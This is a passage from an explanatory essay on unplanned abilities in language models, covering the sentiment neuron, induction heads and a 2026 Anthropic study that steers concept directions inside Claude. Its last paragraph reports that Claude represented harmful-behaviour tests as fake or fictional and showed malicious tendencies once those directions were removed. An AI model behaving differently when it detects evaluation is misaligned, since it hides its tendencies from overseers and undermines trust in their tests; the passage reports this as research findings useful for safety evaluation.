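There is a good case that the capabilities discovered in language models after training continue the earlier pattern of unplanned learned structure. The cause is much the same. The sentiment network tracked opinion because doing so helped it predict characters, and GPT-1's designers reasoned that a model would learn whole tasks because they helped it predict text. In both cases, the training text also shapes what a model learns. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that models do arithmetic much better with numbers that are common in text, much as word statistics shape word vectors. The sentiment neuron surprised OpenAI's researchers, and so did GPT-2's ability to translate French. In both periods, people had to search for what a network had learned, and a set of capability tests can miss an ability just as the probes for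 Go terms missed the weakness behind the ring attack.

GPT-3's abilities would have been very hard to predict from the early findings alone. Most of those findings came from networks trained on a narrow task, and the structure they learned, such as the object units in a scene network, was useful for that task. Predicting varied web text is also a single task, but translation, arithmetic and many other skills help with it, and the early studies gave little indication of how many a network would learn. Most of these studies also examined networks of only one or two sizes, so they could not show at what size an ability would appear. If anything, GPT-1's steady improvement would have suggested gradual progress.

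Studying individual units also contributed less to the path from the sentiment neuron to GPT-3 than it may seem. The GPT-2 paper cites the 2017 work as evidence that language models can do particular tasks with little or no labelled data. It mentions the cells that tracked quotations and line length, but says a finding about a model's behaviour was more of an inspiration. The model was trained to write Wikipedia articles and had also learned to translate names.

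The early findings therefore showed that networks learn useful things nobody planned, and that people may not find out until they look. But they gave little indication of how broad those things would become, and no indication of when they would appear.

### Induction heads

Researchers have since linked some abilities to structure inside language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that a simple mechanism accounts for most in-context learning. It uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

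1. The first head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "sat" now records that "cat" came before.
2. The second, called an induction head, starts from the latest "cat", looks for a position that records "cat" as the previous word, and finds "sat". It then makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The researchers identified these heads by giving models inputs in which a random sequence of tokens appeared twice. Memorised phrases cannot help predict a random sequence, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the input itself.

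"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Among the 34 transformers it studied, those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to that time too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

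For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their overall case circumstantial. Their measure also covers prediction in general, so it doesn't show that induction heads let GPT-3 add numbers. Unlike the addition example, the formation of induction heads left a visible bump in the training loss. Someone watching the loss could have seen that something had changed, but would have had to inspect the network or run tests to learn what it was.

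### Concepts a model uses without writing them

Anthropic looked for structure behind more complex abilities in its Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which it presented in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

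$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at one position in that layer and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. It shows how a small change in layer $\ell$ typically affects what the model writes now or later, and it gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

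One test used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the input nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers, so the "spider" direction did not simply encode the number 8.

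The researchers then removed the ten most active of these directions at each position, but kept those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero. Sentiment classification hardly changed, so Claude seems able to recognise sentiment without this part of its representation.

Another experiment showed that a model does not always use the information an observer can read from it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The direction for "Spanish" had been active in both tasks before the swap, but only the first answer depended on it.

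This method links a representation to an ability more firmly than most of the early studies did, but it covers only part of what a model contains. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers also tested questions they already knew the model could answer. The results help explain those abilities but do not provide a way to list abilities nobody has tried.

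The same study found that tests of finished models can miss malicious tendencies. In some of Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour, directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active, a sign that the model represented the situation as a test. When Anthropic repeated a test with these directions removed, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that the ordinary test had missed. These tests measured what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but capability scores could also be misleading if a model responds differently to tests.
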